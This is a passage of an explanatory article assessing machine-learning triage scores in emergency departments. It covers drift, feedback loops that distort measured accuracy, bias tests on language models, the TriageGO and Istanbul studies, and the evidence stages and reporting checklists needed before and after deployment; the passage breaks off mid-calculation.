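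Before recalibrating a score, a hospital should find out why its outcome rate differs. If its patients are healthier, lower predictions are correct. But if it has few intensive care beds and keeps very ill people on ordinary wards, recalibrating to its own intensive care admissions will lower the predicted risk for patients who are just as ill as those elsewhere. The predictions will then match the hospital's records, but the score will flag too few people.

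### From Boston to Stanford

*Development and External Validation of a High-Precision Model for Predicting ICU Admission* describes the six-hour model, which was trained on records from Boston and tested on MC-MED, a dataset from Stanford.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 350,241 | 42,624 |
| Intensive care or death within 6 hours | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| AUC | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.736 | 0.602 |

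The area under the precision-recall curve is the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. By that average, 26% of flags were false in Boston and 40% at Stanford. The outcome was about equally common in both places, so prevalence doesn't explain the difference.

The AUC barely changed because so many patients did not have the outcome. If a threshold correctly flagged 900 of Stanford's 1,503 critically ill patients, it would also produce about 316 false flags at a positive predictive value of 74%, or 600 at 60%. The extra 284 are only 0.7% of the patients without the outcome, too few to change the AUC much, but staff would have to respond to nearly twice as many false flags.

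An AUC of 0.949 at a hospital across the country is still a good result, but that hospital is also a US academic centre. A hospital that uses a different triage scale, or applies the same scale differently, might give the model a different acuity level for the same patient. None of these figures measures calibration.

### When the hospital itself changes

A model can also go out of date at the hospital where it was trained. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions during COVID-19, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the information x in patients' records. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome y for patients with the same record x.

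The pandemic caused both kinds of drift. More patients arrived with fever and low oxygen, which is data drift. A cough and a temperature of 38.5°C also carried a different risk in April 2020 than a year earlier, which is concept drift, and a model trained in 2019 could not have learned the new risk from its data. Hospital procedures changed too. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, a London study, had to adapt its forecasts because the time it took to admit a patient had become so variable.

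Less dramatic changes can reduce accuracy in a similar way. The ESI changed versions in 2023, so a model that was trained on version 4 levels, or that takes the nurse's level as an input, may now be using levels with slightly different meanings. New record software might fill in a breathing rate of 16 unless the nurse changes it. If rushed nurses left that number in place, patients who were breathing fast would be recorded as normal, and the breathing rate would lose much of its value as a warning sign.

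Drift may be greater in children's emergency departments than in most others because their patients vary so much by season, according to *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, from July 2026, notes that few researchers have studied how quickly triage models lose accuracy, even though models that predict admission from triage data have reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93.

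### The loop that begins at deployment

When staff act on the score, they can change the outcomes that the hospital will later use to check it. Suppose staff in the invented department with 10,000 visits now act on the score's 1,140 flags, 160 of which are correct. If prompt treatment keeps some of those 160 patients out of intensive care, the hospital will count their flags as false.

| | Nobody acts on flags | Treatment prevents a quarter | Treatment prevents half |
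|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Flagged, no outcome | 980 | 1,020 | 1,060 |
| Not flagged, had the outcome | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 14% | 10.5% | 7% |

The score is equally good in every column, but its measured accuracy falls the more it helps patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The AUC dropped as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's true accuracy had not changed. They warn that a hospital could withdraw a tool whose measured accuracy fell because it was helping patients.

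A low score can also change outcomes. If 13 patients whom the score did not flag would have recovered with prompt care, but worsen in the waiting room and go to intensive care, sensitivity also falls to 75%. The same drop can therefore occur whether the score led to treatment that kept 40 people out of intensive care or to delays that put 13 there. In this simple example, the positive predictive value distinguishes the two cases, because it falls to 10.5% if treatment prevented outcomes and stays at 14% if waiting caused them.

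A high score can also cause the outcome it predicts. It may lead a doctor to admit a borderline patient to intensive care, and the admission then counts as a correct prediction. This makes the score look more accurate than it is.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients while keeping or improving its AUC. Their main example is a hospital that rations radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer by predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so those patients now die even sooner. The gap between the two groups widens, the AUC rises, and the model appears to be doing well.

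They also show that AUC can fall whether a score helps or harms patients, depending on what the hospital did before. Suppose nobody used to get an early blood test, and the score now sends flagged patients for one. If the test prevents bad outcomes, flagged patients' outcomes become more like those of unflagged patients, and the AUC falls. Now suppose every patient used to get the test, and the score restricts it to those flagged. Unflagged patients do worse, which also makes the two groups' outcomes more alike and lowers the AUC.

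The proof covers only two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Triage doesn't fit either case neatly, because nurses have always given urgent patients priority. But one realistic exception is enough to show that a stable AUC doesn't prove safety.

Stable calibration can also mean that a score hasn't changed outcomes. If a model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, and 10% have the outcome both before and after the hospital starts using it, the score hasn't reduced the rate of that outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which stays perfectly calibrated after deployment either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is a little strong for triage, because a score might shorten waits or relieve pain sooner without affecting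 who needs intensive care.

Retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions influenced can make it worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial lung to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Patients with a 9% chance are denied the treatment and die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

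In triage the loop could run the other way. The invented 71-year-old had a risk of 5.2%, just above the threshold for level 2. If prompt care halves the risk of patients like him, a retrained model will estimate their risk at 2.6% and recommend level 3. They will then wait longer, and their risk will return to 5.2%. The old pneumonia model rated asthma as protective because treatment had hidden the risk in the same way, but here the score itself led to the treatment.

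### What monitoring can still measure

A hospital can safely monitor the vital signs and complaints going into the model, the share of missing entries, the distribution of scores and the number of flags per day, because treatment comes too late to affect them. These checks would reveal the software that fills in a breathing rate of 16. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cautions that such indirect checks may miss changes that matter clinically. For example, if a new disease put patients with the same record in more danger, every input could still look normal.

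Balcarcel and colleagues recommend also measuring how often staff follow the score's advice. If staff usually follow it and the score's accuracy seems to be falling, successful treatment is a plausible reason. If they mostly ignore it, the model itself is a more likely cause.

Expert review also avoids the problem when clinicians judge the right acuity level from the triage record alone, as in the KATE study. Because they don't use the outcome, treatment can't distort their answer.

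To recover the score's true accuracy from outcomes, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues propose this correction:

True positive predictive value = observed value − E/(share of patients flagged)

E is the change in the outcome rate that the score caused, and it is negative if the score helped. It equals the effect of treatment times the share of patients treated after deployment, minus the same product before deployment. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 10 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 5% to 9%. Then E is −0.10 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.05, or −0.004. In the middle column of the table above, 11.4% of patients are flagged and the observed value is 10.5%, so the corrected value is 0.105 + 0.004/0.114, or 14%.

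In simulations where the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by about 65%, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. The correction needs a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get because doctors treat the sickest patients most. It also assumes that the score affects only the patients it flags, so a hospital can use the outcomes of unflagged patients without correcting them. That assumption is doubtful in triage, because moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer.

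A hospital could instead hide the score for a random sample of patients and check its accuracy on them. This avoids having to estimate the treatment's effect, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to defend once the score is part of normal care. To test whether the score helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives it to randomly chosen staff or units and not to others.

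### Children and older people

One accuracy figure for a whole department can hide large differences between groups of patients. Children are the clearest case, because very few of them become critically ill. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage* (Goto, Camargo and colleagues, 2019) used the same national US survey as Raita and colleagues' adult study. Of 52,037 visits by children, 0.3% ended in intensive care or death, compared with 2.1% of visits by adults.

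In children, the neural network had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.78 for the triage levels, a difference that could be due to chance. The network had higher sensitivity (78% against 54%) but lower specificity (83% against 91%). Based on the published rates, the test set had 41 critically ill children, of whom the network found 32 and nurses had put 22 at level 1 or 2. The network produced roughly 120 more false flags for each extra child it found, compared with 17 for each extra adult in the same survey.

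Rare outcomes also make a score harder to check. A calibration curve needs about 200 critically ill patients, and with critical illness in 0.3% of children's visits, collecting that many would take about 67,000 visits.

Models have more difficulty ranking older patients by risk. In *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, a model that predicts death in intensive care patients had an AUC of 0.935 at ages 18 to 40 but 0.826 above 80. Part of the reason may be that age helps a model rank a 30-year-old against an 85-year-old but does little to help it rank two 85-year-olds. The figures may not apply to triage because these patients were already in intensive care, but the same kind of gap is likely there. The study found little difference between the sexes, with AUCs of 0.877 for men and 0.864 for women.

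Equal calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If the two invented hospitals above were instead two groups of patients, with outcome rates of 2% and 1%, recalibration would make the predicted risks correct for both. But a threshold of 3% would find 80% of the critically ill patients in the first group and only 50% in the second. Finding 80% in both would require a lower threshold for the second group, which would add 48 false flags for each extra critically ill patient found. Adjusting the predicted risks doesn't avoid this choice, so a hospital has to decide whether to use the same threshold for both groups or find the same share of critically ill patients in each.

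### Race, sex and language

The triage levels nurses assign already differ by race and sex. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, notes that in the Kaiser data Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a level. A model trained to copy nurses' levels could learn that pattern even if race isn't an input, because other entries, such as the complaint or how the patient arrived, may partly reflect race. A model trained on intensive care admissions avoids the nurses' errors but could learn any inequality in who gets an intensive care bed.

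Researchers test whether a label alone changes a model's answer by giving it the same case twice with one word changed. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes such a test by Wang, Wang and Yang, based on 120 real emergency visits in Boston. They created 20 teams of language models by combining five open models with four ways of sharing messages. Over 60 runs, adding "Black" made the team's decision more urgent 57 times and never less urgent.

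That is the reverse of the nurses' bias, and it would cause harm by making patients without the label wait longer. It also may not cancel out the nurses' errors, because undertriaged Black patients need a model that detects their illness, and one that raises every Black patient's urgency would mostly raise it for people who are well.

A language barrier could affect a score mainly by leaving information out of the patient's record. A patient who can't explain her symptoms to the nurse may have "unwell" recorded instead of "sudden chest pain spreading to the jaw". Some experiments add a line about the patient's language to an otherwise complete record, which doesn't test for this problem. To test for it, a hospital would need to compare missed cases between patients who needed an interpreter and those who didn't.

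### One added detail

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the largest experiment on stigma in triage, which Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. Using emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open language models which patient should go first. With neutral clinical records, all three models did much better than chance at picking the patient who deteriorated.

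Next, the researchers added a single detail and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

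The result on race doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment with teams of models. Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that lowered a deteriorating patient's priority, so they would not have counted a label as harmful if it made the patient seem more urgent, as "Black" did for the teams.

The study also compared neutral with stigmatizing wording. The stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the two versions did not always give the same information. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Those are different medical situations, so the models may have been reacting to the facts as well as the tone. Similarly, "17 visits in the past 12 months" is blunter than "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" but also more specific.

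The study also doesn't show that models should ignore frequent visits. The researchers added the details themselves, so the patients' outcomes can't show whether real frequent visitors are at lower risk. If they are on average, a model that ranks them lower might be right more often than wrong and still rank the seriously ill ones too low. The 9.4% and 9.5% are also the worst results, not averages, and the effects varied considerably between models. All the comparisons involved two patients at a time, at two US academic hospitals, and none affected anyone's care.

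Removing all such details from the record before running the model would be a crude fix, because some are clinically useful. Injecting drugs raises the risk of a heart-valve infection, and nurses already seem to underuse information about a recent stay in intensive care. Jarrett and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model on their own past patients, add or reword these details, and check whether the patients who later deteriorated are given a lower priority.

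## What happened when hospitals used the scores

Tests on past patients can't show what nurses do when they see a score. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which covers three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System that adopted TriageGO. They compared 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department started using the tool.

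### TriageGO in three departments

Levin and colleagues, who later used the same data to study costs, report how many patients were at level 3 and at levels 4 and 5. Subtracting these from the total gives the figures for levels 1 and 2.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
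| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Level 3 shrank and the two lowest levels grew, as the developers intended.

Nurses also recognized more of the critically ill. They put 78.8% of patients with a critical-care outcome at level 1 or 2 before the change and 83.1% after it. In a department with 200 such patients per 10,000 visits, that would be about nine more at the top two levels. At Yale New Haven, nurses did this while putting a smaller share of all patients at those levels, whereas the models in Raita's and Yun's studies of past records found more critically ill patients by flagging many more people.

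There was no such improvement for patients who had emergency surgery. The share of them assigned to level 1 or 2 went from 41.2% to 39.2%. If about 1% of visits led to an emergency operation, chance could easily explain a drop that small. Still, TriageGO predicts surgery separately to avoid overlooking these patients, and there is no sign in the nurses' decisions that this helped. The low percentages are less alarming than they look because emergency surgery was defined as any operation within 12 hours. Many people with appendicitis meet that definition and can safely wait at level 3, but the overall figure doesn't separate them from patients who are bleeding.

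Patients reached a care area in 8 minutes instead of 12, a difference that matters little for most conditions. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) quotes them as writing that "the most notable changes were experienced by those critically ill" or in need of emergency surgery.

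### What else changed at the same time

The study had no concurrent control group, so anything else that changed between the two periods could look like an effect of the tool. Staggered starts usually reduce this problem, because a single event such as a pandemic wave is unlikely to coincide with all three starting dates. They help much less if the departments start at similar times of year.

Levin and colleagues report that the first department started using the tool on 19 May 2021 and the last on 4 April 2023. Counting 180 days each way, the first department's "before" period ran from late November 2020 to mid-May 2021, and its "after" period from then until mid-November. The last department's periods ran from early October 2022 to early April 2023 and from then until about the end of September. In both departments, the "before" period therefore included the whole winter and the "after"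 period the whole summer. Winter brings more flu and fuller wards, so patients might have moved faster in the second period even without the tool. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected the results. Statistical adjustment can remove some of that effect, but it is hard to separate the effect of the season from that of the tool when both change together.

The first department's "before" period was also a pandemic winter, when intensive care beds were scarce and many people with minor problems avoided hospitals. As both conditions eased, critically ill patients would have left the department sooner and the share of low-acuity patients would have risen.

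The table puts rough limits on how much this could explain. The second period had 7,840 more visits. If all the additional patients had minor problems and would have been at level 4 or 5 anyway, and the other patients were similar to those seen before, the additional patients would account for well over half of the 12,366 extra people at those levels. Nurses would then have moved only about 4,500 patients down. If instead the mix of patients had stayed the same, nurses would have moved about 10,500 down. Both numbers are large, so TriageGO probably did change many decisions, but the study doesn't show which number is closer to the truth.

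The gain in recognizing critical illness is harder to judge because it was only 4.3 percentage points. The three Korean hospitals showed that the share of dying patients whom nurses recognize depends heavily on the kinds of patients involved. A modest change in the mix of critically ill patients at the Yale hospitals could have produced some or all of the gain.

The tool's maker funded the study, and some of the authors worked for its parent company, Danaher. That is a good reason for people with no stake in the product to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

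Taylor and colleagues used intensive care and deaths in hospital to judge the nurses' levels. They did not establish whether the tool prevented deaths or whether delays harmed anyone, and they did not follow patients after the emergency department. *What if AI ran ER triage?* calls this the study's most profound limitation. It matters most for the thousands of patients whom nurses moved to a less urgent level. In the Alberta study by Hao and colleagues, complex patients on the fast track had shorter visits but came back more often. The Yale study would have recorded shorter visits like these but not the returns.

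### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the software's recommendation. Nurses with high agreement rates generally performed better than the software alone, while those with low rates always performed worse than it. This doesn't show that agreeing more often would improve a nurse's performance, because, as the researchers note, the high-agreement nurses may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (the decision-support tool).

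A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time about whether a patient belongs in the top two levels. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and both ignore the screen completely. If their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, these are their agreement rates:

Better nurse: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Weaker nurse: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

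The nurse who agrees with the software more often performs better than it does, and the other performs worse, as in the study, even though the tool has not changed any decisions. Differences between patients could add to the effect. A nurse who works nights may see more people who are drunk or confused, whose records contain little useful information, and so may disagree with the software more often.

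The result gives some support to overriding the tool. A nurse who always agreed with the software would perform exactly as well as it did, so nurses who outperformed it must have done so on patients where they disagreed with it. They may have been good at recognizing when its recommendation was wrong. A hospital that set its nurses a target for agreement would discourage correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

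### More visits and a disputed margin

Levin and colleagues' economic study excludes patients who left before a decision about their care. Visits by the remaining patients rose 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. How much of that money the hospitals kept after expenses depends on how costs are calculated.

Levin and colleagues prefer a method that treats 70% of costs as fixed, because a department has to staff its rooms however many people arrive. Additional patients then add little cost, and the operating margin grows by $12.6 million. The alternative method assumes that costs rise in proportion to revenue, and the margin grows by only $0.9 million. (Levin and colleagues describe this as a constant cost per visit, but that would give a gain of about $3.0 million.) Both gains are calculated before subtracting the price of the tool. For a full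 department that becomes 5% more efficient, the hospital would break even at a price of $66.02 per visit under the first method or $4.69 under the second.

Treating most costs as fixed is reasonable for a few months. Over several years, a department with 10% more patients will probably need more nurses and space, so the true figure likely lies in between.

The more doubtful assumption is that TriageGO made the additional visits possible. A 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients, but room alone doesn't bring people to an emergency department. The end of the pandemic's worst phase explains the additional visits at least as well. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any confounding in the original study carries over to their estimates. Danaher funded this study too, and Levin and Hinson work for one of its subsidiaries.

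### The Istanbul trial

A randomized trial could avoid seasonal differences by comparing patients who arrive during the same weeks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports such a comparison at a public hospital in Istanbul with about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Between 10 October and 1 November 2024, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with the ESI, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with software from the Polish company Infermedica. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, and the software presents further questions before recommending an urgency category. Medical history and vital signs are optional.

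| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 min | 25 min | 35 min |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Odds ratio for death, Infermedica against this system | – | 0.61 | 0.39 |

An odds ratio of 0.39 means that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester. There are several strong reasons to doubt that this difference is real and due to the software. If it were, the software would be one of the most effective measures in emergency medicine.

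The study may not have randomized patients on arrival. Boğa describes an algorithm that picked eligible patients from the hospital's records and divided them among the three systems, balancing age and sex. The study excluded people who visited more than once while it ran and people who were transferred to another hospital once stable. A triage nurse can't know either in advance, so the hospital must have dropped patients after assigning them to a system or chosen the whole sample afterwards. Either could make the groups differ.

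Boğa calls the design randomized in some places and observational in others, and the ethics approval adds to the confusion. It dates from June 2025, seven months after the last visit, and the committee waived consent because the work involved only routine data and standard care. But the hospital's standard was a three-colour scale, which was not one of the systems being compared, and the nurses took 24 hours of training to use those systems.

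Boğa describes no blinding. Nurses almost certainly knew which system they were using, but the physicians who judged complications and triage errors could have been blinded to this. Lack of blinding shouldn't affect whether a death is recorded, but staff who were keen on the new software may have given more attention to patients triaged with it, a possibility Boğa also raises.

The patients assigned to each system also seem to have differed from the start. Boğa sorted them into "good", "moderate" and "poor" risk groups by their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, using the same definitions for all three systems. Twice as many Manchester patients as Infermedica patients were in the poor group, a difference far too large to be chance if about 6,000 patients were randomly allocated to each system. If all the deaths had been in the poor group and the systems had worked equally well,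 Infermedica would still have had about half as many deaths as Manchester. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and other illnesses, which should help, but also for triage level, which is part of what the study was comparing.

Even without these problems, the number of deaths would be hard to believe. Boğa gives a confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47 for the odds ratio, and the width of such an interval depends mainly on how many people died. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is:

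(ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) / 3.92 = 0.098

For two groups of 6,000 with a and b deaths, it should be close to:

√(1/a + 1/(6,000 − a) + 1/b + 1/(6,000 − b))

The odds ratio and its interval are consistent with about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 375 with Manchester. The same reasoning gives about 240 with the ESI. These estimates are rough because the published ratios are adjusted, but they total more than 750 deaths in 23 days among patients who were stable enough on arrival to enter the study. In Rome, 0.4% of patients died within 24 hours of arrival, which would be 24 deaths in a group of 6,000.

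The effect is also much larger than in other research. The 14% fall in mortality that Gruber and colleagues attributed to England's four-hour target is at the high end of what studies of delay have found. For the Istanbul result to be correct, a 20-minute shorter wait would have to prevent about 60% of deaths.

Other figures are also inconsistent or implausible. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts per system for triage errors, yet the results table gives errors out of 6,000, and its 0.93% rate for Infermedica would be an impossible 2.8 charts out of 300. The written definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the emergency department, presumably by mistake. There were nearly as many patients aged 76 to 85 (2,673) as aged 26 to 35 (2,747), which would be very unusual in a general emergency department. Satisfaction scores fell in oddly narrow ranges, from 8 to 10 with Infermedica,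 7 to 9 with the ESI and 6 to 8 with Manchester. Boğa concedes that the findings "seem unexpected" and asks for studies at other hospitals, but does not explain these patterns. Until independent researchers can examine the patient-level data, the trial shouldn't count as evidence that software reduces deaths.

Even a flawless version of this trial could have overstated the time Infermedica saves, because all three groups shared one department and its doctors. If Infermedica moved its patients forward, the other patients may have waited longer. Part of the 20-minute difference could be this extra waiting in the Manchester group, and that part would disappear if the hospital used Infermedica for everyone.

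### Nurses against a model at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* is more reliable but narrower in scope. At six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 574 triage nurses predicted, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. The researchers compared the nurses' predictions with a model's for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. Nobody acted on the predictions, so the study can't show any effect on waiting or on patients' health.

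The researchers report the model's results at several thresholds. The table uses a predicted risk of 30%, where the model and the nurses predicted similar numbers of admissions. The nurses' counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions predicted correctly | about 5,910 | 6,455 |
| Admissions missed | about 3,210 | 2,668 |
| False predictions of admission | about 5,400 | 4,195 |
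| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The model correctly predicted more admissions and raised fewer false alarms, so it did better than the nurses however the two errors are weighed. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how hard the task was, because the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and predicting that every patient would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time.

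The model had the advantage of the patient's history, including earlier visits and admissions. It also used the nurse's triage note and ESI level. Because the study compared a nurse's quick yes or no with a model that already had the nurse's written assessment, it doesn't show how well software would do without a nurse.

Adding the nurses' answers to the model did not improve its accuracy, which was 86.2% with them and 86.7% without. The researchers conclude that the nurses contributed nothing extra, but their test was too crude to establish that. They gave the model and the nurse one vote each and required a majority to predict admission. Both votes therefore had to be for admission, so the nurse could cancel a prediction of admission but never add one. A better test would use the nurse's answer as an input to the model and fit its weight from the data. The study also lacks nurses' answers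 for about one visit in eight, and those visits may have been during the busiest hours.

The researchers had bed planning in mind, and an early forecast of admission could help with this even though admission is a poor measure of urgency. They did not measure bed use, staffing or costs. The headline of epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) credits the model with reducing work, but nurses had one more question to answer at each triage.

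### Wider use and reports of harm

Hospitals are adopting these tools before stronger evidence is available. All nine Shanghai departments that Jiang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 used the same triage software, which reads vital signs from the hospital's system and recommends one of four levels. The study measured nurses' intention to use the software, not patient outcomes. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts is expanding its use of an AI tool for triage nurses.

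Reviews of the field do little to settle whether these tools help. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched for studies of workload, safety or triage performance from 2014 to 2024 and included eight, most of them based on past records. They conclude that AI can reduce staff workload, but the results they list under that heading are AUCs and other measures of accuracy, not hours or tasks. Ashour and colleagues included studies up to the end of 2025, but their economic and equity figures are projections, not observed results. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* warns that hospitals may be adopting tools before anyone has tested them at several sites. A brief search found no other randomized trial of an acuity score in an emergency department, though it could have missed one.

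There is also little research on harm. The closest review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found no study that reported a serious adverse event due to AI triage. It covers primary care rather than emergency departments, and some of its studies were small. In one by Verzantvoort and colleagues, software rated the urgency too low in 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms. Finding no dangerous error in 126 assessments is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

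Harm from an acuity score would also be hard to recognize. Suppose TriageGO recommends level 4 for a man with indigestion, the nurse agrees, and a doctor on the fast track sends him home after an hour. He dies of a heart attack that night. His family and the hospital would probably attribute his death to a missed diagnosis, and perhaps nobody would ask what level the software had recommended. In a study that follows patients only until they leave the emergency department, he would count as a low-acuity patient with a short stay.

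## The evidence needed before and after a score is used

A hospital could trace a death like that to the software only if it had logged what the nurse saw and followed patients after they went home. It has to plan the logging and follow-up before any nurse sees a score. The stages below run from testing on old records to routine use. The stopping rules and the people named are suggestions, since no regulator prescribes them.

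| Stage | Main measurements | Reason to stop | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Critically ill patients found with as many flags as nurses raised; calibration | The score finds no more than the nurses did | Developer, with an outside statistician |
| External validation | The same, at hospitals that supplied no training data | The gain over nurses disappears | Researchers with no stake in the product |
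| Silent trial | Missing entries, delay before the score appears, flags per day, local calibration | Recalibration doesn't fix the risks, or staff couldn't answer the flags | The hospital's emergency and safety leads |
| Small supervised use | Overrides, triage time, levels changed, near misses | Serious harm after a nurse followed the software | Senior clinicians who had no part in buying it |
| Controlled trial | Treatment times, deaths, harm to patients moved down | Interim results show harm | An independent safety board |
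| Monitoring | Inputs, flags, overrides, expert review of sampled records | An unexplained change in any of these | A hospital committee that can switch the tool off |

### From old records to the triage desk

A retrospective test can show that the triage record contains information nurses aren't using, but not whether the entries will reach the software in time on a busy evening or what a nurse will do with the score. Most research has not gone beyond retrospective tests. Of the 92 models that Miles and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 84 used only existing records and four reported any calibration. Newer work on language models has not gone much further. Srirag and colleagues found one prospective study among the 46 papers they reviewed, and clinicians or other people judged the output in only 11.

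External validation means something slightly different for TriageGO because its developers train a new model for each hospital. Good results in Connecticut support their method of building models, but a hospital in Ohio would get a model that nobody has tested.

A silent trial runs the finished model on live patients without showing staff the output. A department with 200 visits a day would collect 10,000 visits in 50 days, including about 200 critically ill patients at a prevalence of 2%. If the score identified 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 86%, which is precise enough to detect a large shortfall in sensitivity but not a small one. The silent trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before staff act on the score and change the outcomes, so the hospital should keep the results as a baseline.

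Nurses then start using the score on a few shifts, with a senior clinician reviewing every patient whose level it lowers. They should enter their own level first, so that the log records which decisions the software changed. Small delays become visible at this stage. An extra 30 seconds per patient adds up to 100 minutes of nursing time a day in a department with 200 daily visits. Safety is harder to establish, because even if 300 patients move down a level and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%.

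The hospital should keep monitoring the tool for as long as it uses it. Because the feedback loop distorts measured accuracy, experts should also judge a random sample of triage records each month without knowing the outcomes. Someone should check which acuity level the tool recommended for every patient who dies within a week of going home. After a change to the model version or threshold, the tool should again run for a few weeks with its scores hidden from staff.

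The maker can run many of these tests, but it shouldn't decide whether its own product passed.

### What the reporting guides require

Researchers have agreed on checklists for most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and applies to studies that develop or test a prediction model. Its 27 items cover where the data came from, when staff recorded each input, how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing values, and how well the model performed in different patient groups, among other things. A 2025 companion, TRIPOD-LLM, covers large language models.

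PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge such a study. Its 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it cover the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Separating the two is useful because a carelessly built model can still do well in a sound test. Most published ratings of triage models predate this version or don't use it. Miles and colleagues, who rated three of 25 studies as having a low risk of bias, used the original PROBAST, as did Ashour and colleagues in 2026.

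DECIDE-AI (2022) is the reporting guide for studies of small-scale, supervised use. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers have to describe the users and their training, how often users followed the advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.

CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomized trials. A trial report must identify the software version, explain how staff handled poor or missing inputs, describe how the output affected decisions and analyse the software's errors. CONSORT was updated in 2025, so a new trial should follow that version together with the AI items. A trial that randomizes whole hospitals should also follow the separate extension for that design. A report that followed CONSORT would have shown whether the Istanbul study assigned patients on arrival or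 picked them from the records afterwards.

None of these guides sets a minimum accuracy. Researchers can report a dangerous model in perfect compliance with TRIPOD+AI.

### How many patients a trial needs

At Yale New Haven, nurses put 21.2% of critical-care patients at level 3 or below before TriageGO and 16.9% afterwards. Suppose a trial aims to detect a fall of that size. For an 80% chance of finding it, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each arm needs this many critical-care patients:

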